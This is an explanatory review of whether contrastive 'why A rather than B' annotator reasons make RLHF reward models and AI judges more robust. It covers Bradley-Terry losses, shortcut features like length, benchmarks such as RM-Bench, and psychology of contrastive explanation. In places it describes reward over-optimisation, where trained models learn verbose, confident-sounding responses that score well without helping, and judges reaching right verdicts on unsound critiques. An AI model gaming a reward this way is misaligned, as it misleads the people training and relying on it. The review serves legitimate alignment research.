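# Contrastive "why this rather than that" judgments as an oversight signal for language models

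## What a contrastive reason adds to a rating or a choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments of its responses and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those judgments. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

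An annotator, a person who judges responses to produce training data, nearly always either scores a single response or picks the better of two. Neither the score nor the choice records the annotator's reason. A contrastive reason explains why one response is better than a particular other response, for example "A gives the right date and B does not". It is still an open question whether adding such reasons makes reward models more reliable, especially on unfamiliar data and under heavy optimisation.

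People, language models and automatic correctness checks can all rank responses, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes. Here, "overseer" means the person or AI judge who supplies the judgment.

### Ratings and choices

A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale. Lambert gives a typical scale, from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt, often with a strength attached. One common scale has five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An early Anthropic project used eight options with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response.

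In practice, developers use a mix of formats. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes early projects in which annotators ranked groups of responses, scored six or more responses and then ranked them, or chose between two. Whatever the format, developers often reduce the result to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response and discard how strongly the annotator preferred one to the other.

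Choices pick up differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then had to say which response was better, with no option to call two valid responses equal, and write a justification. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

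These choices are noisy, though. Agreement on the raw preferences, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the team dropped outlying annotations and pairs with no clear winner. Choices are also relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen response can itself be wrong if the alternative was worse.

### From judgments to a reward model

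A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a score. To train it on pairs, developers need a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

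P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

The training loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

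The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them in the wrong order. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the dataset. The only information the loss uses from the annotator's judgment is which response won.

Developers who have ratings can instead train the model to predict the rating by minimising squared error. Wang and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that this makes little difference to accuracy on matched data.

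A generative reward model, also called a judge, reads a prompt and the responses to it, writes a critique, and then gives a verdict on which response is better. *GRAM* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which a language model reads both responses and predicts only the label of the better one. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, Wu (2025) says critiques are easier to interpret than bare scores and give finer-grained guidance. However, some training algorithms need extra processing to use them.

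Outcome-only training, the usual way to train a judge, rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label, regardless of what its critique contains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this works much less well for judging than for mathematics. A maths problem usually has a huge number of possible wrong answers, so a right answer is good evidence of sound working. A verdict has only two possible values, so random guessing is right half the time and a correct verdict is weaker evidence that the critique was sound.

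A judge trained only on outcomes can reach an unsound correct verdict, one that matches the label but rests on a false, trivial or irrelevant reason. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The human critique favours A because B contains historical inaccuracies. The judge also picks A, but it describes both responses as factually correct and praises A for its structure. Outcome-only training would still give the judge full reward, because its choice matches the label.

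### Optimising against the reward

Developers can use a reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Best-of-N selection generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

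Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward for a response y, where π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from that copy. DPO puts this implicit reward into the same Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly. Because it uses the same labels, it does not resolve anything they leave unspecified.

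All of these methods favour responses with a high reward, including those whose reward is high by mistake. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising but quality doesn't. Lambert gives the example of models learning to write verbose, confident-sounding responses, which score well without being more helpful.

### Two rewards that fit the same label

An example shows where the mistakes can come from. Suppose the prompt asks when a treaty took effect. Response A gives the right date in three paragraphs, Response B gives a wrong date in one line, and the annotator picks A.

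One candidate reward gives 2 points for correctness and none for length, and a second does the reverse. Under both, A scores 2 and B scores 0, so both predict the annotator's choice with probability 0.88. Their predictions differ on a new pair in which the correct response is short and the wrong one is long. The table shows the probability that the correct response wins under each reward, and under a third that splits the points between correctness and length.

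| Reward | First pair: correct and long against wrong and short | New pair: correct and short against wrong and long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points for correctness | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 point for each | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 points for length | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Every row has the same loss on the first pair, about 0.127, so training on that pair doesn't favor any of them. On the new pair, the length reward has a loss of 2.127. Best-of-N with that reward would return the longest of the N responses, and a larger N would make the selected response longer.

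The label "A" fits all three rows. The reason "A gives the right date" fits the first much better than the last.

Length in this example is a shortcut feature, meaning a property that goes with preferred responses in the data without making them better. Wang and colleagues' *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats quality as a list of dimensions z (accuracy, coherence, politeness, length and so on) with a list of weights w that depends on the prompt and the pair. A scalar reward is an attempt to learn the weighted sum w·z. The label shows which response had the larger sum but not what the weights were. If most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give detail and politeness more weight on every prompt, including those where neither matters. Oprea and Bâra's *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise argues that one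 choice compresses many criteria, so a model may learn to favour longer or more polite responses.

Collecting more labels can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the dataset has 100 pairs like these, and in ten of them the correct response is the shorter one. The average loss is still 0.127 for the correctness reward but rises to 0.327 for the length reward, so training now favours correctness without anyone writing a reason. The ambiguity therefore does the most damage when labels are few, or when the shortcut and the real quality almost always occur together. Part of the benefit of a reason is that one sentence may replace a batch of well-chosen pairs.

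Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer some indirect evidence for this. They had language-model judges compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, then kept those comparisons fixed and learned only how much weight to give each attribute. With 256 labels from each data source, this method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four judges they tested. With the full training set, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. One explanation they suggest is that overall labels show which response is preferred but not which attribute judgments or priorities should change. They did not test that explanation separately, but the pattern is what we would expect from the example above.

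In the same study, verbosity was associated with preferred responses in one dataset, Nectar, and with rejected responses in another, PPE Best-of-K. A blanket rule such as "ignore length" would therefore not solve the problem either.

A judge who gives a contrastive reason, such as "A gives the right date and B does not," reports an observation about the two responses and implies that it decided the choice. Cao and colleagues found that judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons even when they chose different winners. Similarly, on 21 cases picked for disagreement between models, seven human raters had 92.8% agreement on attributes but 57.6% on the overall verdict. If this pattern holds widely, the more valuable part of a reason is what it reveals about the judge's priorities. The pattern may not hold for facts, since judges who picked different winners had only 64.2% agreement on factual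 accuracy. On a question about dates, the observation itself could therefore be new information.

Having annotators rate each attribute separately recovers some of the missing information. HelpSteer2-style ratings would show A ahead on both correctness and verbosity, but not which of the two decided the choice. Developers can also fix the criteria and their weights in advance. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues think this suits tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but fails in open conversation or role-play, where the relevant criteria change from one prompt to the next. Annotators write their reasons after seeing the pair, so they can name whatever mattered in that comparison.

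### Four routes into training

The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for a written reason, so anyone who collects reasons has to decide how they will affect the model. There are four main options.

1. Asking for the reason may change the label. An annotator who has to defend the choice of A may look up the date first, and may end up choosing B. Training then uses the label alone, and the developer could delete the text.

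2. The reason may be text to imitate. Wang and colleagues in *HelpSteer2-Preference* built a "Pairwise Justifier" this way. It reads the prompt and both responses, and learns to reproduce the annotator's explanation followed by a statement of which response is better. This trains the model on the annotator's phrasing as well as the point. In their 2024 test, the imitation lowered accuracy compared with training on the bare choice.

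3. The reason may be a standard for grading a judge's critique. The judge writes its own critique in its own words, and earns extra reward if it makes the same main points as the human. Wang and colleagues in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* took this route, with better results than outcome-only training. In the French Revolution example, the judge would still get credit for its verdict but none for its critique.

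4. The reason may become a new comparison pair. Someone takes response A, changes the date to a wrong one, and leaves everything else alone. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair: two responses that differ in one chosen property and otherwise as little as possible. Both are equally long, so the length reward gives the correct one a probability of 0.50, with a loss of 0.693. The correctness reward still gives 0.88 and 0.127. An ordinary scalar reward model can learn from this pair with no change to its loss.

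How a developer uses the reasons matters because annotators may misreport what drove their choice. A wrong reason does little harm if the developer asked for it only to make the annotator look more carefully. It does more harm if a model copies it, a grader scores critiques against it, or an editor builds new pairs from it.

### How researchers measure robustness

A reward model is robust if it stays accurate on new kinds of data, when shortcut features vary, and when a model is optimised against the reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model or judge favours the better response, so random guessing scores 50%.

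RewardBench is the broadest of them, with 2,985 tasks in four categories. Each task has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning compares correct with incorrect maths and code. Wang and colleagues found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that some Chat-Hard labels come from GPT-4 and others from people. On the human-labelled subsets their best model came within 2.2 points of a leading rival, but on the GPT-4-labelled ones it trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points. They suspect that the rival had trained on GPT-4's judgments. A high score can therefore partly reflect agreement with GPT-4.

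*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) avoids that problem by using objective correctness as the label. Its pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. There are 350 pairs, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and each judge sees every pair twice with the order swapped, so always picking the first response gives no advantage. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing in 2024. That model is now old, so its result is better evidence of how hard the test was for judges at the time than of how well current judges would do.

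*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the correctness-or-length example. It presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles each: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. For most of the test, the same model wrote both responses, so a reward model could not score well by recognising the stronger writer. Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers comparisons where the correct response has the more elaborate style, "normal" those where the styles match, and "hard" those where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that scored only length would do very well on the easy comparisons and very badly on the hard ones.

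Real reward models of the time were somewhere in between. Skywork-Reward, among the best in 2024, picked the correct response 46.6% of the time when style favoured the wrong one. Liu and colleagues also report one reward model's scores for three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation got 4.48, a copy with "entanglement" wrongly substituted for "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer wrong version got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct explanation therefore has a probability of about 0.50 of being preferred to the altered copy and 0.46 of being preferred to the longer wrong version.

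A reward model trained on pairs similar to those in RM-Bench can learn the benchmark's pattern, and its score is then no longer informative. Cao and colleagues fitted attribute weights to their RM-Bench pairs and found that several judges then agreed almost perfectly with the labels. They link this to the clear style differences in those pairs.

None of these fixed sets of pairs directly tests the third part of robustness, because optimisation produces responses that no benchmark author wrote. To test it, researchers have to run the optimisation and check the result with something other than the reward they optimised. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model's score on the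 second reward model stopped keeping pace with its score on the first. Liu and colleagues report that a reward model's RM-Bench accuracy correlates strongly with how well language models perform after training against it. This makes RM-Bench a useful stand-in for running the optimisation, but a correlation across reward models doesn't guarantee the result for any single one.

### Does the explanation help, or the contrast?

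If adding contrastive reasons to a set of labels improves a reward model, the contrast itself might have helped by singling out the difference between the two responses. Or any explanation might have helped, because writing one slows annotators down or because text carries more information than a single-letter label.

In the treaty example, "A is clear, polite and gives a date" explains why A is good, but all of it could also be true of B. "A gives the right date and B does not" is more useful because its second half identifies what B lacks. When the question is why A rather than B, philosophers call A the fact and B the foil. A pairwise label also involves a contrast, even without a written reason, because the annotator has seen the two responses side by side.

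Comparing "label only" with "label plus contrastive reason" cannot separate these possibilities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the Pairwise Justifier with training on the bare choice, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared graded critiques with outcome-only training. In both cases the model sees the two responses either way and the difference is whether training uses human reasons, so these comparisons test the effect of explanation rather than contrast. To test contrast, an experiment would need another group of annotators who also choose between the two responses but write a separate critique of each, at the same length and with the same time available.

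## How people explain by contrast

The terms "fact" and "foil" come from philosophers' work on why-questions. Only part of that work applies to annotators, because it is mostly about what causes events such as fires and famines, whereas an annotator is defending a preference.

### One event, several right answers

Most events have many causes, and people mention very few of them. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire. Oxygen and a spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. He thinks the right choice of cause often depends on a comparison.

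Suppose India has a famine. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in another year, but not why it happened in India rather than in another country that had the same drought. The Indian government's failure to stock enough food may explain the second contrast. The explanations differ because the two questions compare the same famine with different foils.

Bas van Fraassen had already made the foil part of the question. AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* lists three parts of a why-question: the topic (the fact in question), the contrast class (the alternatives to it) and the relevance relation (the kind of factor that counts as an answer). *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) illustrates the relevance relation with a story. A guest on a terrace asks why a tower must have such a long shadow, and the host answers with family history.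 The angle of the sun would also have been a correct answer if the guest had been asking for a different kind of factor.

The philosopher Germund Hesslow argued that what needs explaining is a difference between an object and the things we compare it with. The psychologist Denis Hilton treated explanation as part of a conversation, in which a helpful speaker mentions the cause that the listener is missing. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) develops this idea formally. It derives several typical features of explanations, some of which earlier formal theories had to build in, from the dynamics of conversation and the assumption that "why" and "because" communicate dependence. If that is right, explaining by contrast is a habit of cooperative speakers rather than a fixed rule, and we would expect people to drop it when the listener needs something else.

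Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought this literature to AI researchers. Miller argues that people always explain an event relative to another that did not happen, even when nobody mentions the alternative. But Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think people also ask why something happened simply out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind.

When a question doesn't state its foil, the listener has to guess it. Someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he answered that banks are where the money is. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone.

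In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess the foil of a why-question, meaning the alternative the questioner had in mind. About 50 people read 15 short scenarios, each ending in a why-question, and picked the foil. Three other groups of about the same size judged the same alternatives differently. One picked the event that could happen next, another picked the alternative closest to what happened, and the third picked the alternative that could have happened instead. The third group's answers matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

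An annotator who compares two responses can see the foil, but when someone rates a single response, a comment such as "too brief" is relative to an imagined response that nobody else can see. Language models may guess that foil wrongly. In Besch and Gerstenberg's scenarios, GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in 10 of 15 cases, and the older Llama-3.1-70B in 12. Newer models may do better, but a developer can avoid the problem by having annotators refer to both responses in each reason they give.

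### The difference condition

Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. Its difference condition requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, the case in which Q did not happen.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, in which the explanation cites a cause of P that would not have caused Q if Q had happened. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

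Lipton asks what would happen to this explanation if Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, since both had invited him. Under the difference condition, the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford didn't send one.

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. It needs a principled account of what counts as a counterpart. Real cases also rarely have only one difference, and he leaves open how to handle differences that favor opposite outcomes. This second gap matters a lot for annotation, because two responses to a prompt nearly always differ in several ways.

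### Do people pick the cause that makes the difference?

Experiments on this conflict, partly because they offered people different ways to answer.

Beller and Bender (2015), in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, asked 111 German students whether wood floats on water because of the wood or because of the water. Both matter, since floating depends on how the two densities compare, but the students had to choose one. With no comparison, 68.4% chose the wood. The share was 90.0% when the researchers first said that a piece of coal sinks in water, and 33.3% when they instead said that the same piece of wood sinks in oil.

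The comparison also changed how the students explained their answers. The share of explanations that drew a contrast rose from 35.5% to 64.4%, while the share that gave the physically complete account, by mentioning both factors or the relation between them, fell from 32.9% to 19.2%.

The effect was smaller when students could assign responsibility to both factors. In a second experiment, 128 students marked a line to show how far carbon dioxide or the air was responsible for the gas staying low, where 5 out of 10 meant both were equally responsible. The average was 5.94 with no comparison, 6.45 after a comparison with another gas, and 4.92 after a comparison with another medium. About 53% of explanations now cited the relation between the two factors, with or without a comparison.

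Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, attribute the earlier result to the forced choice. They ran two experiments with 80 Chinese students each and let them credit several factors jointly. In the first, a river current carries a sailboat to one place, and on another trip the current and a wind carry it somewhere else. Of the students who saw both trips, 75% credited the current and the wind together, and only 15% credited the wind alone, although the wind was the only difference between the trips. Of those who saw only the second trip, 77.5% credited the current and the wind together.

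Their second experiment used everyday cases, such as a stone breaking a piece of glass. Joint answers were again the majority, at 74.4% without a comparison and 68.1% or 66.3% with one, depending on the type of comparison. Wang and Zhu conclude that contrasts did not affect people's attributions.

That seems too strong for their data. Their overall test grouped all the single-factor answers together, so it could not detect a shift from one factor to another. Of the 40 students given no comparison, none attributed the breaking to the glass alone. Of the 40 who read that the same stone does not break a steel plate, 16 did. The comparison had a clear effect in that case, though most students still gave the joint answer.

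A forced choice between two responses is closer to Beller and Bender's first experiment, while a request for a contrastive reason is a direct request for the difference between them. Wang and Zhu expect that a direct question, such as why the glass broke rather than the steel plate, would get people to name the contrasting factor. They didn't test that wording on the glass, and their sailboat question, which was worded as a comparison, mostly failed to get people to name such a factor.

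Work on categories also supports the contrastive account. Besch and Gerstenberg describe a 2017 experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who asked people to explain why an item belonged to a category. People's explanations implicitly contrasted that category with an alternative, and this affected how well they learned the categories. Chin-Parker and Bradner found that changing the background to a question changed the style of explanation people gave.

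### Noticing differences and learning from them

People have to notice a difference before they can cite it. In *Splitting the Differences*, Markman and Gentner (1993) propose that people compare two things by lining up their corresponding parts. A difference between corresponding parts is called alignable, as when two responses give different dates for the same treaty. A difference is nonalignable when a part of one response has no counterpart in the other, as when only one includes a joke.

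People tend to list more differences between similar things than between dissimilar ones because similar things have more corresponding parts. Most of the differences they list are along dimensions that both things share. Annotators should then find it easier to explain a choice between two drafts of one essay than between an essay and a poem. Their reasons should also focus on points that both responses address, so a useful warning that appears in only one response may get less attention than a date that appears in both. These claims about annotators are predictions from the theory, not results that Markman and Gentner reported.

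Explaining also changes what people learn. In three experiments, psychologists taught people made-up categories and asked some of them to explain why items belonged where they did. The explainers were more likely to discover a broad rule behind the categories than people who described the items, thought aloud or studied freely. Those who gave descriptions were better at remembering the details of individual items.

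Looking for a broad rule can also hinder learning. In a later study, people learned from ten labelled items in which the most obvious pattern sometimes had two exceptions. Each item also had unique features that allowed perfect classification. When there were exceptions, explaining made learning worse because it encouraged people to look for a broad pattern and overgeneralise. Other experiments found that explaining helped people come up with broad rules but had no effect on how well they checked those rules against the evidence.

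An annotator who explains hundreds of choices might therefore settle on a more consistent standard, but might also adopt a rule such as "the more detailed answer is better" and apply it where it fails. None of these experiments involved judging text, so neither outcome is certain.

### From causes to merits

Miller distinguishes a justification, which explains why a decision is good, from an explanation of the process that produced it. An annotator's reason for preferring a response is usually a justification. "A gives the right date and B does not" justifies choosing A if the statement is true and the date matters for this prompt. It does not establish that the date led the annotator to choose A, and people sometimes invent the cause of a choice afterwards.

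This means that anyone can check much of a justification against the two responses, without knowing what was in the annotator's mind. It also means that the causal half of Lipton's theory no longer applies. The comparative half still works if we replace causes with merits. To justify preferring A to B, the annotator should cite a merit of A that has no counterpart in B, or a fault of B that has no counterpart in A.

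Lipton's objection to Lewis applies to weak reasons. If responses A and B both give the right date, the date is no reason to prefer A, just as an invitation from Monash is no reason to prefer Monash to Oxford if Oxford has also sent one.

Changing the foil also changes which features explain a classification. Miller describes an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods by features such as legs and eyes. The system classifies a picture as a beetle rather than a spider because the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. The number of legs doesn't explain why it chose beetle rather than fly, because flies also have six. In Miller's simplified table, beetles and flies differ only in that beetles have two eyes and flies have five.

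What the theory lacks is a way to weigh differences, which any judgment of quality needs. With the quality scores z and weights w from the previous section, A's lead over B, summed over each quality i, is

lead = Σ w_i (z_i(A) − z_i(B)).

An annotator giving a contrastive reason typically mentions one or two large positive terms. The negative terms, where B is better, are easy to leave out, though the annotator can include one by adding something like "although B is better organised". When the two responses score the same on a quality, its term is zero, even if both do badly.

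### Short reasons and shared faults

A contrastive reason is short because the annotator can skip the zero terms, the points on which the responses are equal. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, measured how much contrast shortens explanations for software agents that choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent collects its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the absence of a colleague who keeps better coffee in her office. Explaining why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's requires only two of them, that it had its own card and that it preferred using that one.

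Winikoff then generated 1,000 random plans and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length while the full ones kept growing. Winikoff's program shortens explanations by deleting whatever does not help to rule out the foil, so this result is not evidence of how briefly people explain.

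People did not always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanation either. Winikoff showed 104 people a full and a contrastive explanation for each of six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was throwing it. The contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, since that was true for both methods. Winikoff suggests that people may not have thought of throwing as a likely alternative, so the explanation did not match what they wanted to know.

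*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives an example about hiring. A company hired someone partly because that person applied, but it could only have rejected them if they had applied too. An explanation of why the company hired them rather than rejecting them can therefore leave out the application.

Omitting a shared precondition usually does no harm, but omitting a shared fault does, because a developer wants to know about it. Suppose a user asks when the Great Wall of China was built and whether it is visible from the Moon. Response A correctly dates most of the surviving wall to the Ming dynasty, and Response B wrongly dates it to the Tang. Both also include the false claim that the wall is visible from the Moon.

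An annotator picks A and writes, "A names the right dynasty and B does not." This explanation is true and brief, and it gives a good reason for the choice. It satisfies the merit version of the difference condition but contains nothing about the Moon.

The label also leaves out the false claim about the Moon, which both answers make. Suppose the right dynasty adds 2 points to an answer's reward and the false claim subtracts m. Then r(A) = 2 − m and r(B) = −m. The difference is 2 whatever the value of m, so the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is always 0.88. Training on this pair therefore gives the reward model no information about how much to penalise the Moon claim. Adding the contrastive reason doesn't help, because it leaves out the claim too.

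| What the annotator supplies | Evidence about the dynasty | Evidence about the Moon claim |
|---|---|---|
| A choice | A wins, with no reason | None |
| A contrastive reason | States the difference | None |
| A rating of each response | A scores higher, with no reason | Lowers both scores, with no reason |
| A separate critique of each response | States which date is right | States the error in both |

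The last two rows assume that the annotator notices the error. An annotator looking only for differences has less reason to check a sentence that appears in both responses.

Comparing other pairs can expose a mistake that two responses share. If a third response gives the right dynasty and correctly says that the wall is not visible from the Moon, the Moon claim is the difference between that response and A. The problem is worst when every available response makes the same mistake, which is a real possibility when one model wrote them all. Best-of-N selection would then return a response with the mistake, however large N is.

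Choosing pairs of responses also involves a trade-off. Lipton, whom Miller quotes, thinks a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Markman and Gentner's account likewise implies that similar responses are easier to contrast. But more similar responses can also share more faults, and a contrastive reason covers less of what is in them.

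The simplest remedy is to also ask annotators whether anything is wrong with both responses. If people leave out shared points because those points don't answer the original question, they should mention them when asked about them directly. Wang and Zhu's students, at least, readily credited factors common to both cases once the questionnaire allowed it.

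## How comparing two responses changes the judgment

An annotator who sees two responses side by side may judge them differently from one who sees each response alone. If so, both the label and any reason the annotator gives for it depend partly on how the developer asked the question.

### The same responses, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. In the rating format, annotators scored one response from 1 to 7. In the comparison format, they saw two responses and picked the better one or called them equal. Crowdworkers judged 500 pairs in both formats, with four people per item and a separate group of 13 for each format. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats.

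The team then converted the ratings into choices, with a response rated 5 beating one rated 4 and equal scores counting as a tie. The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. The table shows the distribution of the human judgments.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
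| Ratings: first wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most disagreements between the two formats were mild, with one giving a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs for people and 8.9% for GPT-3.5. Human ratings were also closer in the reversed pairs, differing by 1.28 points on average, against 1.58 where both formats picked the same winner.

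Some of the human disagreement is also ordinary noise, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choices against the majority of three others in the same format and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats, so changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the annotator did. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since each label in the table pools three people, and two pooled labels should agree more often than one person agrees with a pool. Format may still have a real effect, but probably one much smaller than 59.4%.

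GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of judgment, which removes that source of noise but leaves another, its sensitivity to the order of the responses. The comparison prompt offered no tie option, and the team recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order. This happened on 47.1% of pairs, so many of the "ties" reflected order sensitivity.

In a further test, annotators viewed both responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. When converted into choices, these scores disagreed with the separate ratings, which used the same scale, on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing both responses together can by itself change the judgment. But the team did not report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first, so the size of the effect is unclear.

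### What the annotators wrote

Bansal and colleagues also collected written explanations for 50 pairs, with three people per judgment. In the examples they discuss, people comparing two responses tended to write more and to focus on the differences. People rating a single response mostly said why it was good or named something wrong with it. The explanations were similar in both formats for a question about who had scored the most goals for Manchester United, where one response was wrong. The team published six examples and did not count how common these patterns were across all 50 pairs.

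Two of the examples show how annotators can leave out faults that both responses share. In one, both responses describe the Age of Empires video games and both break off mid-sentence. Four of the six rating explanations mention the cutoff, but none of the three comparison explanations do. All three people comparing the responses thought the second was more informative, and it won. But the raters preferred the first, by 5 to 4, and one noted that the second had simply copied the text supplied with the instruction.

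In the other example, the instruction asked for a question with a blank to fill in, and neither response contained a blank. Only one of the three people comparing the responses mentioned this. In all six rating explanations, the rater mentioned some requirement the response failed to meet. The second response won the comparison, partly because one annotator found the first "kind of boring in comparison", but the raters gave the second response 2 and the first 4.

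It is harder to say which qualities each format favours. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare responses. But in the paper's analysis of the example with the missing blank, density helped the second response in the comparison and hurt it in the ratings.

### What the format did to the reward model

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and judges compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

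The choice-trained model did better than the rating-trained model when people compared responses directly, but not when they rated each response separately. In direct comparisons, randomly chosen Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1%. In separate ratings, the rating-trained model gained 5.0 percentage points over random Alpaca responses and the choice-trained model gained 4.3.

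The two reward models were also trained with different losses, squared error for ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for choices. To test whether this caused the difference, the team converted the ratings into choices and trained on both datasets with the same loss. The difference remained, so it came from the labels. The model trained on direct choices still did better in evaluations that used comparisons (47.3% to 45%) and worse in those that used ratings (42% to 46%).

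Annotators normally write contrastive reasons while comparing two responses, so a reward model trained on those reasons may have an advantage on any benchmark whose labels also come from comparisons. Benchmarks that use objective correctness, such as JudgeBench, are less exposed to this bias.

### When an irrelevant feature decides

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing responses gives irrelevant features more influence over newer AI judges' decisions. They recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. They then had a language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and asked the judge to choose again.

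Across four open models, the rewrite flipped the judge's preference in an average of about 35% of cases when the judge compared the responses directly, and about 9% when it scored them separately. All three kinds of rewrite had similar effects. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters changed its preference in 37.8% of comparisons, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion did so in 32.8%.

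The team also built pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, and confirmed this with a program. They told the judges to consider only those instructions, so the right answer was a tie. Judges gave both responses the same score on 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but called a tie on only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly, even though the comparison prompt offered a tie and told them to be objective.

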